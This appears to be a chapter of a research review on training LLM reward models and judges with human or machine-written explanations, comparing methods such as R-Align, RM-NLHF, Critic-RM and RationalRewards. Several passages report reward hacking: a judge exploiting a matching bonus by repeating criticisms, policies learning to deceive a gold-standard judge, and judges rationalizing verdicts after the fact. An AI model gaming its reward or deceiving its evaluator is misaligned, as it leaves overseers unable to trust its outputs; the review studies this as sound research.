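In one example, a user asked for advertisements for something called Tips. The user wanted them to convey that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and set a "count limit" of 100. The experts preferred answer B, as did two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini.

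| Expert reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Missed | Matched |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | Missed | Missed |
| A goes over 100 characters, counting hashtags | Missed | Matched |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Matched |
| Rationale consistency | 0/4 | 3/4 |

o3-mini liked B's emoji, its labels and its heading, which promised advertisements under 100 characters. It didn't check whether they were. Outcome accuracy gives both models full marks here.

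The experts' third reason depends on how they read the request, because all four of A's advertisements fit within 100 characters if the hashtags don't count. To match the experts' reasons, a judge therefore needs to be careful and to interpret the request as they did.

The Qwen team tested 19 models this way. o3-mini chose the right answer about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best models scored only about 0.4 on consistency. The team calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later, which the tests didn't show.

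The measure doesn't depend much on which model does the matching, since two very different ones gave almost identical scores (R² = 0.983). Models also ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing pairs labelled by other annotators (rank correlation 0.85). The researchers don't report how well one expert's reasons match another's, so we can't tell how far 0.4 falls short of what a person would score.

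### Why the reward is a product

In training, the reward for a judgment is

R = average precision × verdict correctness,

where verdict correctness is 1 or 0. Average precision is higher when the judge matches more of the expert reasons and lists them earlier. For each matched reason, take the share of matches among the reasons listed up to that point. Then add up these shares and divide by the number of expert reasons.

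Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the judge lists five, three of which match. If the matches come first, average precision is (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If they come last, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 = 0.36. The reward is zero if the verdict is wrong or if none of the reasons match.

If the scores were added instead of multiplied, a judge could still earn credit for a lucky guess, or for good reasons followed by the wrong verdict. The researchers also tried rewarding the reasons alone, but this failed because the judge began to give verdicts inconsistent with its own reasons.

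The product also lets training continue on pairs where every verdict is right. The training algorithm samples eight judgments of each pair and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all eight verdicts are right, outcome-only training gives every judgment the same reward and has nothing to reinforce. For a judge that is right 90% of the time, with independent samples, this would happen on 0.9⁸ = 43% of pairs. With the product, rewards still differ because the scores for reasons differ. Many other graded scores would differ too, so this advantage has little to do with what the reasons contain.

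### More accurate verdicts on unfamiliar tests

The Qwen team trained two models, with 14 billion and 30 billion parameters, on HelpSteer3, changing only the reward. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell which of two answers to a difficult question is correct, and RM-Bench tests whether it notices subtle errors and ignores style.

| Test | 14B, outcome only | 14B, with reasons | 30B, outcome only | 30B, with reasons |
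|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| – knowledge | 55.8 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 73.4 |
| – mathematics | 78.6 | 91.1 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| – code | 85.7 | 90.5 | 76.2 | 95.2 |
| RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| – chat | 72.3 | 75.7 | 68.7 | 74.9 |
| – code | 77.8 | 82.2 | 81.3 | 84.4 |

The researchers write that both models improved by more than 7% on JudgeBench. For the larger model, this is true only in relative terms, because its gain in the table is 6.3 points. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, so that gain amounts to 22 more correct verdicts, eight of them on the 42 code pairs. It is about twice the standard error expected from the choice of pairs alone, and the researchers don't report how much results vary between training runs. The smaller model's gain of 9.1 points is less likely to be due to chance.

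During training, the two kinds of judge reached the right verdict about equally often. The benefit appeared on tests from other sources. The reasons may have steered the judge away from shortcuts that happened to work on HelpSteer3, but regularization without explanations can have the same effect.

The researchers then used each 30B judge to train the same language model for 90 steps. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the model's score rose from 41.1 to 62.0 with the outcome-only judge and to 69.1 with the judge trained on experts' reasons. On the hard prompts, it rose from 12.6 to 19.1 and 21.2, respectively. The confidence intervals of the two trained models overlap on the hard prompts but not on creative writing.

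The paper calls its benchmark scores state of the art, but the lead was small. An earlier judge that used written principles scored 81.4 on JudgeBench, judging only two fewer pairs correctly than the Qwen team's best. On RM-Bench, the smaller Qwen3-8B had already scored higher with the rubrics from *Auto-Rubric*. The benchmark comparison also leaves out GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, although the researchers measured the rationale consistency of both. The comparison with outcome-only training is better evidence about the effect of training on reasons than the ranking is, and newer judges won't make it obsolete.

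### How outcome-only training changes the reasons

Outcome-only training made the judges' reasons less like the experts'.

| Measure | Before training | Outcome only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

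Judges trained only on outcomes increasingly wrote general remarks, such as that one answer was more detailed. The Qwen team thinks these judges stop checking for evidence because checking takes effort and barely affects the reward.

The near-disappearance of one-sided praise is weak evidence that the judge improved. GPT-5 had removed praise and vague remarks from the expert lists, and MetaJudge gives vague reasons no credit, so a judge trained on this reward would learn to avoid both even if it got no better at judging.

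In creative writing, the judge trained on experts' reasons finished 0.085 ahead of the judge trained only on outcomes. The outcome-only judge fell 0.071 below the original model, while the judge trained on reasons rose only 0.014 above it. So the reasons mostly prevented damage there. Keeping the judge close to the original model, as ANCHOR does for ordinary reward models, might have prevented much of that damage without reasons. Yet creative writing is also where the trained policy gained most.

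### R-Align

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter reward in *R-Align*. A judgment earns 1 if the verdict is right and another model confirms that the judge identified the decisive reasons in a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. They call a right verdict that fails the second condition "spurious correctness". The table compares their 14-billion-parameter judge with one rewarded only for correct verdicts.

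| Test | Accuracy, outcome only | Accuracy, R-Align | Spurious share of right verdicts, outcome only | Spurious share, R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.5% | 76.3% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.1% | 92.0% | 29.0% | 14.6% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.7% | 65.7% | 45.7% | 26.9% |

The reasons improved much more than the verdicts. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, accuracy changed by 0.6 points at most. Even so, policies trained with the R-Align judges scored higher on average across eight benchmarks. The average rose from 59.4 to 61.7 with the larger judge and from 57.6 to 59.7 with the smaller one. But with the smaller judge, the score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, fell from 30.3 to 26.9.

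Lai and colleagues argue that a judge's reasons predict its usefulness better than its accuracy does. On HelpSteer3, the share of judgments with both the right verdict and the right reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with the policy's average score, compared with 0.366 for accuracy alone. But much of that gap comes from one judge, RRM-32B, which was as accurate as Qwen3-14B but led to a policy that collapsed during training. For the other six judges, the published scores give correlations of 0.90 and 0.81, respectively. RRM-32B is evidence against relying on accuracy alone, since 59% of its right verdicts came with wrong reasons, but it is only one case.

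When GPT-5 used extended reasoning and reached the right verdict on HelpSteer3, it missed the decisive reasons only 11.7% of the time. The Qwen team's consistency scores may therefore be low because strong models find the main fault but omit several lesser ones that experts listed. Those omissions would lower rationale consistency but matter less for the verdict.

Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, produced R-Align's reference explanations. It merged the annotators' comments for HelpSteer3 and wrote explanations from the preference labels alone for the rest of the data. The gains therefore can't show that people have to write the reasons.

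### RM-NLHF

A third method keeps more of the outcome reward. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the judge 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right verdict, and a bonus for a right verdict with suitable reasons. To earn the bonus, the judge's main points must match the annotators' with an F1 score above 0.5. F1 balances the share of the judge's points that match against the share of the annotators' points that the judge found. If the annotators made four points and the judge makes three, two of which match, F1 is 0.57 and the judge earns the bonus. Unlike in the other two methods, a lucky guess still earns 1.

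Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human comments. For the others, a second model, trained alongside the judge, predicted the bonus. This step was necessary. In a smaller experiment, training with the bonus for half of the pairs and a plain outcome reward for the other half did worse than outcome-only training throughout.

The 7-billion-parameter judge did better with the bonus on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The published average rises from 61.6% to 64.8%, but the seven published scores with the bonus average 63.4%, so the mean gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2. The effect on a trained policy was clearer. Averaged over four language-model judges, the policy trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3% of comparisons on Arena Hard v2, and the policy trained with an outcome-only judge won 39.4%. The RM-NLHF policy wrote shorter answers, so a preference for length doesn't explain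 its higher win rate.

The judge also learned to exploit the bonus. When the researchers rewarded only the share of human points it found, it wrote too many criticisms. When they used F1 instead, it repeated the same criticism after long training, so they had to tell the matching model to check for repetition.

### Does the judge act on its reasons?

All three methods reward a judge for giving good reasons and a right verdict, but not for basing the verdict on the reasons. A judge could pick the better answer by its style and separately learn to list the other answer's faults. The auxiliary loss in the robot experiments had the same weakness. A language-model judge is more likely to use its reasons, because it writes them first and they are part of its input when it produces the verdict, but this order doesn't guarantee that they affect the verdict. Training on reasons alone failed, which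 shows that a judge can give good reasons without reaching the right verdict.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* calls this problem "post-hoc rationalization". One way to detect it is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the judge makes up reasons to fit the change. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changed the metadata labels shown to language-model judges of summaries. The judges often rationalized in response, though asking them to reason in a structured way reduced the problem considerably. The experiments covered only summarization and did not include confidence intervals, so they give reason for suspicion but don't reliably show how common the problem is.

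A more direct test would fix the fault that the judge names. In the advertisement example, someone could add the name "Tips" to answer A and see whether the preference for B weakens, much as He and colleagues edited answers to test explanations of a reward model. Another test would replace o3's reasons with o3-mini's just before the verdict. If the verdict never changes, the written reasons don't affect it. None of the three training studies reports either test.

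In an RM-NLHF experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro revised answers using only a judge's criticisms. On HumanEval+, a programming test, the revised answers were correct 87.2% of the time with RM-NLHF's criticisms and 82.3% with those from the outcome-only judge. The same judge had selected the answers in both cases, so RM-NLHF's criticisms were more useful. This shows that they identify real faults, but the judge's verdict may still depend on something other than its criticisms.

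Even a judge that acted on its reasons and matched the experts perfectly might not have learned what decided the experts' choices, because the reasons experts write down may not be the ones that decided them. In Wu's experiment, people wrote fluent justifications for choices they hadn't made.

### Human content or a denser signal

The appendices of *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* include no run with machine-written or shuffled reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* has no such control either, and acknowledges that human critiques "may not be necessary". The gains could therefore come from the content of the human-written reasons, or from using a reward that distinguishes between judgments with the same verdict.

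The Qwen team expects human annotation to remain necessary because even the strongest models recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons. But a model's list of reasons might still be useful for training even if it omits many of an expert's points. This needs to be tested, and other researchers have trained judges on machine-written reasons.

Some evidence suggests that the human comments contain useful information. Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 criticisms as correct or incorrect, then asked language models to do the same. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was right 49.0% of the time when it was given only the answers and the criticism, and 85.7% when it judged the criticism by its similarity to the human comments. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 73.5% and 91.8%. The comments helped the stronger grader less. The test was small, and the researchers didn't try using comments from a strong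 model as the reference.

Shuffling the reasons between pairs would be a poor control for the Qwen team's method. An expert's reason for one pair almost never fits another, so the product that sets the reward would nearly always be zero and the judge would learn very little. With shuffled reasons, RM-NLHF would still give a reward of 1 for a right verdict, but it would almost never add the bonus, so the training would become outcome-only.

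A better control would use the preference strengths already in the dataset. HelpSteer3 records how strongly each annotator preferred an answer, and the Qwen team's judges also label each preference as slight or significant. A judge could get more reward for a correct verdict when it also gets the strength right, which would provide a graded signal without using any reasons. If this produced similar gains on JudgeBench, the content of the reasons would probably matter little. A second control would have a language model write the lists of faults, with the same number of points for each pair.

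The Qwen team says that its method adds no burden beyond asking annotators to organize their reasons, since asking for reasons already makes annotators more careful. That is reasonable for HelpSteer3, which already existed, but for a new dataset, three annotators following HelpSteer3's rules would write between 330 and 1,650 words about each pair. The outcome-only judges were not given extra preference pairs to match this effort.

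## Explanations written by machines instead of people

The annotators for HelpSteer3 wrote hundreds of words about each pair of answers, while a language model can write a reason in seconds. If machine-written reasons train reward models equally well, developers don't need to pay people for them. But any improvement could have two causes besides the content of the reasons. A judge that writes out its reasons does more computation before its verdict than one that answers immediately. And when a stronger model writes the reasons, the judge may learn some of that model's knowledge from them. An experiment has to rule out both to show that the content helped.

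### Learning to explain a known preference

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, came close to doing this. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats

r = β × log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

as the reward and puts it into the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability under a frozen earlier version, and β is a constant. Just and colleagues added a term for the rationale:

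L = DPO loss − γ × log π(rationale, given the prompt, both answers and the preference).

The model therefore learns to explain a preference it has already been given. It doesn't generate rationales when it later answers users, so it gets no extra computation then. In the main experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct generated the rationales and was also the model being trained, so no stronger model was involved either.

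GPT-4o judged which model gave the better answer to each of 512 test prompts. On the Orca dataset, plain DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to beat the original model in 60% of comparisons. With rationales, 3,000 pairs were enough, and the win rate eventually passed 66%. In direct comparisons on both Orca and UltraFeedback, the model trained with rationales beat the DPO model more than 60% of the time.

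It also wrote much shorter answers and did slightly better on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that Just and colleagues used to check for hallucination (made-up facts).

| Training data | Answer length, DPO | Answer length, with rationales | TriviaQA, DPO | TriviaQA, with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 2,021 | 364 | 34.9% | 35.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 2,066 | 1,299 | 31.5% | 33.1% |

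The gains on TriviaQA are small, and its short factual questions are a weak test of whether a model makes up facts in long answers. The win rates come from a test that suited the rationales, since the prompt asked GPT-4o which answer was more "helpful, harmless, and concise" and the machine-written rationales often praised conciseness. In UltraFeedback the preferred answers were longer than the rejected ones, at 1,305 characters against 1,124, yet training with rationales still shortened the model's answers. The rationales may have corrected a spurious preference for length or added Mistral's bias toward brevity.

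Brevity probably doesn't explain all of the improvement from rationales. On AlpacaEval 2.0, models trained with and without rationales wrote answers of similar length, and rationales also raised the win rate after a correction for length.

### Shuffled and reversed rationales

Just and colleagues ran the shuffling test that most studies of explanations leave out. They moved detailed rationales between pairs so that none matched its answers, then trained a model on them. This model won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the original rationales. In another test, a model trained on rationales with reversed meanings won 10%.

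These results show that the text has to fit the pair, which counts against the idea that any extra training target would help. The model trained on shuffled rationales did worse than plain DPO, which won a little under 40% of such comparisons. Learning to write text unrelated to its input probably damaged the model. A milder control would add a harmless target, such as the text-generation loss that Yang, Ding and colleagues used to regularize reward models.

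One experiment comes close to that comparison. ORPO, an alternative to DPO, already trains the model to generate the preferred answers. Adding rationales to ORPO still helped. The model trained with them won 55% of comparisons, and the model trained without them won 43%.

General rationales, which mentioned qualities such as clarity and directness, led to faster learning than detailed ones, which analysed the particular answers. For Zephyr-7B, one of the models tested, detailed rationales only drew with plain DPO (48% to 51%), while general ones won 55% to 58%. If a few general criteria account for most of the benefit, an instruction to be clear and direct might achieve much of it without thousands of rationales, but Just and colleagues didn't test this.

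Which model wrote the rationales made little difference. Training with rationales from Llama-3-8B or the smaller Phi-3-mini also worked better than plain DPO, although each model learned slightly better from its own rationales.

### When a rationale should save data

Just and colleagues also used information theory to ask when a rationale helps. Suppose that someone has read the prompt and both answers, S, and wants to predict the preference, Z. The rationale, R, supports the preferred answer with probability q. The mutual information I(Z; R | S) is the number of bits that R adds about Z. For two levels of initial certainty, their formula gives these values:

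| Chance that A is preferred, judging by the answers | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

A reliable rationale is most informative when the answers alone leave the preference uncertain. This doesn't explain why rationales help in training, where the label already gives the preference, so a rationale that only indicates the better answer adds nothing to it.

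Their second result bounds the gap between a model's training loss and its loss on new data:

gap ≤ √((2σ²/n) × (information about Z in the weights + extra information)).

Here n is the number of pairs and σ describes how much the loss varies. Without rationales, the extra information is whatever the weights store about the prompts and answers beyond the preferences. With rationales, it is at most δ + η₁, where δ limits what the weights store beyond the preference and the rationale, and η₁ limits what a rationale contains beyond the preference. Suppose the weights store 1 unit about the preferences, and the extra information is 8 units without rationales and 1 with them. The totals are then 9 units and 2 units, so training without rationales would need 4.5 times as many pairs for the same bound.

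The argument depends heavily on δ being small, which amounts to assuming that rationales stop the model from memorizing. Just and colleagues only partly justify this assumption. The bound is also tightest when η₁ is small, meaning that the rationale contains almost no information beyond the preference. But in the example of correctness and length, the rationale "because it is correct" was useful for the information it added to the label. The theorem also describes a model that reads the rationale and predicts the preference, whereas their training method does the reverse.

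The experiments are more convincing than the theory, but they evaluate policies rather than reward models. DPO's formula defines a reward, so one could check how often that reward ranks unseen pairs correctly, including pairs from another dataset. Just and colleagues instead judged the answers the policies wrote. A policy can write better answers without having a reward that generalizes better, and an auxiliary loss that helps a policy may not help a reward model.

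### Critiques before a score

Critic-RM, which first appeared in 2024, is a reward model that learns from its own critiques. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B write ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. They kept a pair of answers only if the one people preferred had the higher average score. The same model then either summarized the critiques or ranked them and kept the best two. During training, Critic-RM first learned to write critiques, then gradually shifted to predicting a reward from the answer and its critique.

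The table compares its accuracy with that of a scalar reward model, which outputs only a number. Both used the same base model and preference pairs. CrossEval, QA Feedback and SHP are the tests Yu and colleagues considered out of distribution.

| Model | RewardBench | CrossEval | QA Feedback | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 86.4 | 70.1 | 58.3 | 65.1 |
| Critic-RM, summarized critiques | 89.6 | 73.0 | 60.4 | 67.9 |
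| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 90.5 | 74.7 | 60.2 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B as a judge, no further training | 84.0 | 71.8 | 59.2 | 63.3 |

Yu and colleagues report that Critic-RM improved accuracy by 3.7% to 7.3%, a range that combines two comparisons. The relative gain over the scalar model was 3.7% to 4.7%, or 3.2 to 4.1 percentage points. The upper end of the range comes from a comparison with a 405-billion-parameter Llama judge that had not been trained on Critic-RM's preference pairs.

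The critiques improved out-of-distribution results by 1.1 to 4.6 points, about the same as on RewardBench, so they didn't help more with unfamiliar data. Most of the improvement on RewardBench came from the safety questions, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to more than 94%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly.

Critic-RM had no stronger teacher, so its gains may have come from the content of the critiques or the extra computation. Learning to write critiques may also have regularized the network. Testing a version that learned to write critiques but scored answers without them would help separate these effects. The filter could have helped too, because it removes pairs where the human label may be wrong. Yu and colleagues found that skipping it hurt performance, and CLoud, which also used critiques but without such filtering, reached only 87.6% on RewardBench with the same pairs.

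### Reasoning and repeated votes

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) controlled better for the effect of writing reasons in *Generative Reward Models*. They trained one Llama-3.1-8B judge to name the better answer immediately and another to reason first. The reasoning judge learned from its own attempts through outcome-only training, which favoured reasoning that led to the right verdict over reasoning that led to the wrong one.

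After training on UltraFeedback, the two judges and a Bradley-Terry model all scored about 73% to 74% on new pairs from the same dataset. On RewardBench, the reasoning judge scored 81.9% and the immediate judge 78.9%, and the Bradley-Terry model did worse than both. So most of the benefit on RewardBench may have come from using the language model's own text output instead of a new reward head, whether or not the judge gave reasons.

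The reasoning judge's 3-point lead also came partly from taking the majority vote of 32 judgments. Mahan and colleagues found that voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench, so with a single judgment the two judges might have scored about the same. As with Critic-RM, reasoning made the most difference on safety questions.

The case for reasoning is much stronger in their second experiment, which used training pairs about mathematics, code and logic. On new pairs from the same source, the reasoning judge scored 90.2%, slightly below the roughly 94% of the models that didn't reason. But on RewardBench's reasoning questions it scored 87.2%, compared with 70.8% for the immediate judge, while the Bradley-Terry model did worse than guessing. Voting added only 4.9 points on RewardBench here, so it can't explain that gap. On the other RewardBench questions, however, the reasoning judge scored 75.0%,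 below the 78.0% of the original Llama model, which had no further training as a judge.

### Reasons from a stronger model

Judges trained on better-written reasons did not always score higher. Mahan and colleagues' Llama judge scored 69.6% on RewardBench when the first round of training used GPT-4's reasoning, and 77.3% when it used the judge's own. After two more rounds on its own reasoning, the judge that started with GPT-4's reasoning reached 78.3%.

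Mahan and colleagues also trained a judge on reasoning that a model wrote after being told the right verdict. It matched their best judge on new pairs from the training dataset but did worse than the original Llama model on RewardBench. They suspect that it learned to imitate a style of reasoning it couldn't reproduce on unfamiliar questions. A judge that imitates human annotators' reasons could have the same problem, because those reasons are also written by someone else after the choice. The Qwen team avoided imitation by letting the judge write its own reasons and rewarding those that matched the experts'.

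In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) nevertheless succeeded in using reasons written after the fact to train a reward model for generated and edited images. They started with 80,000 preference pairs that had no reasons attached. A teacher model, Qwen3-VL-32B, saw each pair with its human label and wrote a justification covering qualities such as faithfulness to the request. The teacher then had to recover the preference using the justification but not the label, and about 72% of the justifications passed this test. An 8-billion-parameter student learned to write justifications without seeing the labels.

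| Model | MMRB2, new images | MMRB2, edits | GenAI-Bench, new images | GenAI-Bench, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 59.4 | 61.7 | 55.1 | 50.1 |
| Student imitating the teacher, without preference labels | 57.4 | 65.6 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| RationalRewards | 64.2 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 80.1 |
| Teacher | 64.1 | 67.3 | 66.9 | 76.3 |

The student model outperformed its teacher, so it learned something beyond what the teacher could already do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the method of recovering rationales, because a student that simply imitated the teacher did much worse. But the imitating student was trained without the human preferences, and those alone could account for much of the difference.

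RationalRewards used 10 to 20 times less training data than comparable scalar models. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the teacher learned in its own training, which the figure leaves out because it counts only preference pairs. Isolating the effect of the rationales would require a comparison with a scalar model trained from the same 8-billion-parameter student on the same 80,000 pairs. Their main experiments use existing scalar models instead.

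The same limitation applies to the policy results. Training the image generator FLUX.1-dev against RationalRewards raised its benchmark score from 61.0 to 70.3, while using the teacher as the judge raised it to 66.5 and using an existing scalar reward lowered it to 60.1. Preference training on rationales therefore added something beyond the teacher's knowledge, but the scalar reward was also trained on different data.

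### Scalar models on equal terms

Surveys such as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) list poor generalization among the weaknesses of scalar reward models, but the evidence from current benchmark scores is less clear. Critic-RM scored at most 91.0 on RewardBench, by averaging over 32 critiques, while *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists a scalar Skywork model with only 4 billion parameters at 93.4. The 8-billion-parameter version scores 73.4 on JudgeBench. That is well above the 62.9 of an earlier Skywork model of similar size, but below the 82.0 of the Qwen team's larger judge, which was trained on experts' reasons.

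*Think Twice* (2025) reports that reasoning judges outperformed scalar models once they had more than 14 billion parameters, while a 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge trailed even weak scalar models. Newer training methods still give mixed results on unfamiliar tasks. In *RM-OPD* (2026), a judge that learned from several specialist judges beat one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning by 5.3 points at picking the best of several pieces of creative writing, but lost by 2.8 points when comparing pieces in pairs. None of these rankings isolates the effect of writing reasons, because the models also differ in size, data and training.

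In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed most of these differences by training a scalar and a generative reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same preference data. The generative model was clearly better at choosing between answers on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of its advantage disappeared when they used the two models to train policies. Even the advantage in choosing isn't purely an effect of reasoning, because the data included human-written rationales that only the generative model could use.

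Part of the problem is turning a verdict into a score. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, usually the probability of the judge's verdict. After writing out its reasons, a judge often gives its verdict a probability near 100%, so a slightly better answer and a much better one get nearly the same score. Wang and colleagues instead had the judge compare several answers and gave each a reward based on its number of wins. This raised the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.8% to 41.3%.

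The evidence for reasoning is stronger in a related task, predicting how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. Value models make these predictions to help guide reinforcement learning. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that a generative value model had only modestly lower error than a scalar one on its training distribution, but less than half the scalar model's error on harder competition mathematics.

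*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to separating the three causes. Liu and colleagues used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge that scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict those scores, some immediately and others after reasoning. They then trained policies against the small judges and had the gold-standard judge grade the results. Agreement in the table is a statistic that reaches 100 when two judges agree perfectly.

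| Small judge | Agreement with gold-standard judge | Policy's gold-standard score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Eventually falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold-standard judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Eventually falls |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Eventually falls |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold-standard judge | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold-standard judge | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

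Training on the stronger model's reasoning made the difference. Extra computation wasn't enough, because the judge that learned to reason by trial and error led to the same failure as the judges that didn't reason. Having the stronger model's criteria as rubrics wasn't enough either. Agreement with the gold-standard judge predicted these outcomes poorly, as the 4-billion-parameter judge had the lowest agreement of the five.

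But the same gold-standard judge supplied the training scores, the reasoning to copy and the final grades. Liu and colleagues read the successful policies' answers and found that the policies had learned to deceive this judge, so the copied reasoning may have passed on the judge's blind spots rather than better judgment.

Agreement also rose with the amount of reasoning the judges copied, from 79.9 with about 43 tokens per answer to 86.0 with 200 and 89.3 with 982. The longest reasoning also produced the highest-scoring policies. Longer reasoning adds both computation and more of the stronger model's text. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) describes a control, used there on classification tasks, that could help separate the two. It replaces each rationale with a similar number of meaningless filler tokens, so the model gets the extra processing steps without any content. For a judge,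 this would give a lower limit on the benefit of computation, since filler can't record intermediate results as words can.

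## Comparing human descriptions with less abstract ones in training agents

To test whether human abstractions matter, an experiment has to compare two descriptions that contain the same information, only one of which uses concepts that people find natural. Experiments on reward models haven't made this comparison cleanly, but some with game-playing agents come close. These are only indirect evidence about reward models, because the game supplies the reward and the agents learn how to act, not what people want.

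### Red tiles on a grid

In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) trained agents to uncover pictures on a four-by-four grid. Every tile but one starts covered. The agent uncovers tiles one at a time, gaining a point for each red tile and losing one for each white tile, until it has found all the red ones. An agent that can guess the pattern early uncovers fewer white tiles.

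The patterns came from 272 people. Each saw boards with one tile hidden and chose the colour that would make the board follow "a very simple rule". The next person saw the result with a different tile hidden, and so on. Kumar and colleagues kept the 500 most probable boards. They also trained a small neural network to fill in hidden tiles on these boards, then had it generate control boards in the same way. The control boards had similar statistics to the human ones, such as the number of red tiles.

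People did better on the human boards than on the control boards. The basic agent did better on the control boards, even though it had trained only on human boards. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) calls this "a quite astonishing finding". Perhaps boards that one neural network generates are easier for another to predict.

Other agents had an extra target. While playing, they also predicted an embedding of the whole board, with the loss

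L = reinforcement-learning loss + c × mean squared error of the predicted embedding.

The embedding came from one of five sources:

- Human descriptions: between 9 and 12 people described each board in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it.
- Coordinate lists: a template gave the row and column of every red tile.
- Basic programs: DreamCoder, a system that writes programs, found instructions for drawing the board by moving a pen.
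- Programs with learned abstractions: DreamCoder also turned instructions that it often repeated into new commands, such as one for drawing a U shape.
- The board itself, tile by tile.

A coordinate list specifies the board completely, so a human description can't contain more information about it. This makes the coordinate lists a much better control than most controls in the reward-model studies. The table compares each agent's performance on unseen human boards and on control boards.

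| Extra target | Human boards compared with control boards | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Worse | < 0.0001 |
| The board itself | No significant difference | 0.252 |
| Coordinate lists | Worse | 0.0016 |
| Human descriptions | Better | < 0.0001 |
| Basic programs | No significant difference | 0.11 |
| Programs with learned abstractions | Better | < 0.0001 |

Only agents trained with the two more abstract targets showed the human pattern. The agent trained on human descriptions also scored highest on human boards, but on control boards it did worse than the agent with no extra target (p = 0.021). Training agents to predict coordinate lists or the board itself improved performance on both kinds of board.

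All the agents had trained on human boards, so the control boards tested distribution shift, and the human descriptions made performance on them worse. The descriptions helped only when the new boards followed rules that people find simple. A reward model may be closer to that case, because it has to predict human preferences. But Kumar and colleagues didn't run a good test of that case, which would keep the human patterns and change something else, such as the size of the grid.

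The control also has a weakness, because the sentence encoder that turned the descriptions into embeddings was trained to put sentences with similar meanings close together. Two coordinate lists are almost the same sentence with different numbers, so their embeddings may preserve less about the board than the lists do. Predicting the board itself avoids this problem and didn't produce the human pattern either, but it also differs from using human descriptions because it involves no language encoder.

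DreamCoder had no access to the descriptions, yet when it could learn new commands, its programs tended to be short for the boards that people could describe briefly. It had apparently found some of the same abstractions in the boards alone. So an algorithm can replace the people who write descriptions, at least on a small grid where researchers have chosen suitable basic instructions. People may still be necessary in another way, because their idea of a simple rule shaped the boards that DreamCoder learned from.

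### Colour, shape or texture

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on a problem much closer to causal confusion. Agents saw four objects and had to pick the odd one out, such as the only green object among purple ones. During training, some agents also predicted sentences like "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". A program generated these sentences, and the agents didn't receive them as input or need them at test time.

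In the confounded version, the correct object in training was unique in colour, shape and texture, so it was impossible to tell from the reward which property mattered. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Each agent's explanations mentioned only one property.

| Property explained in training | Chose the object with that property in the test |
|---|---|
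| Colour | 95.5% |
| Shape | 87.5% |
| Texture | 86.2% |

Without explanations, agents chose the object with the unique colour 55.4% of the time, the one with the unique shape 24.2% and the one with the unique texture 15.4%. Colour was the easiest property to learn, much as length can be for a reward model. The explanations overcame this bias even though the reward did not depend on one property more than the others.

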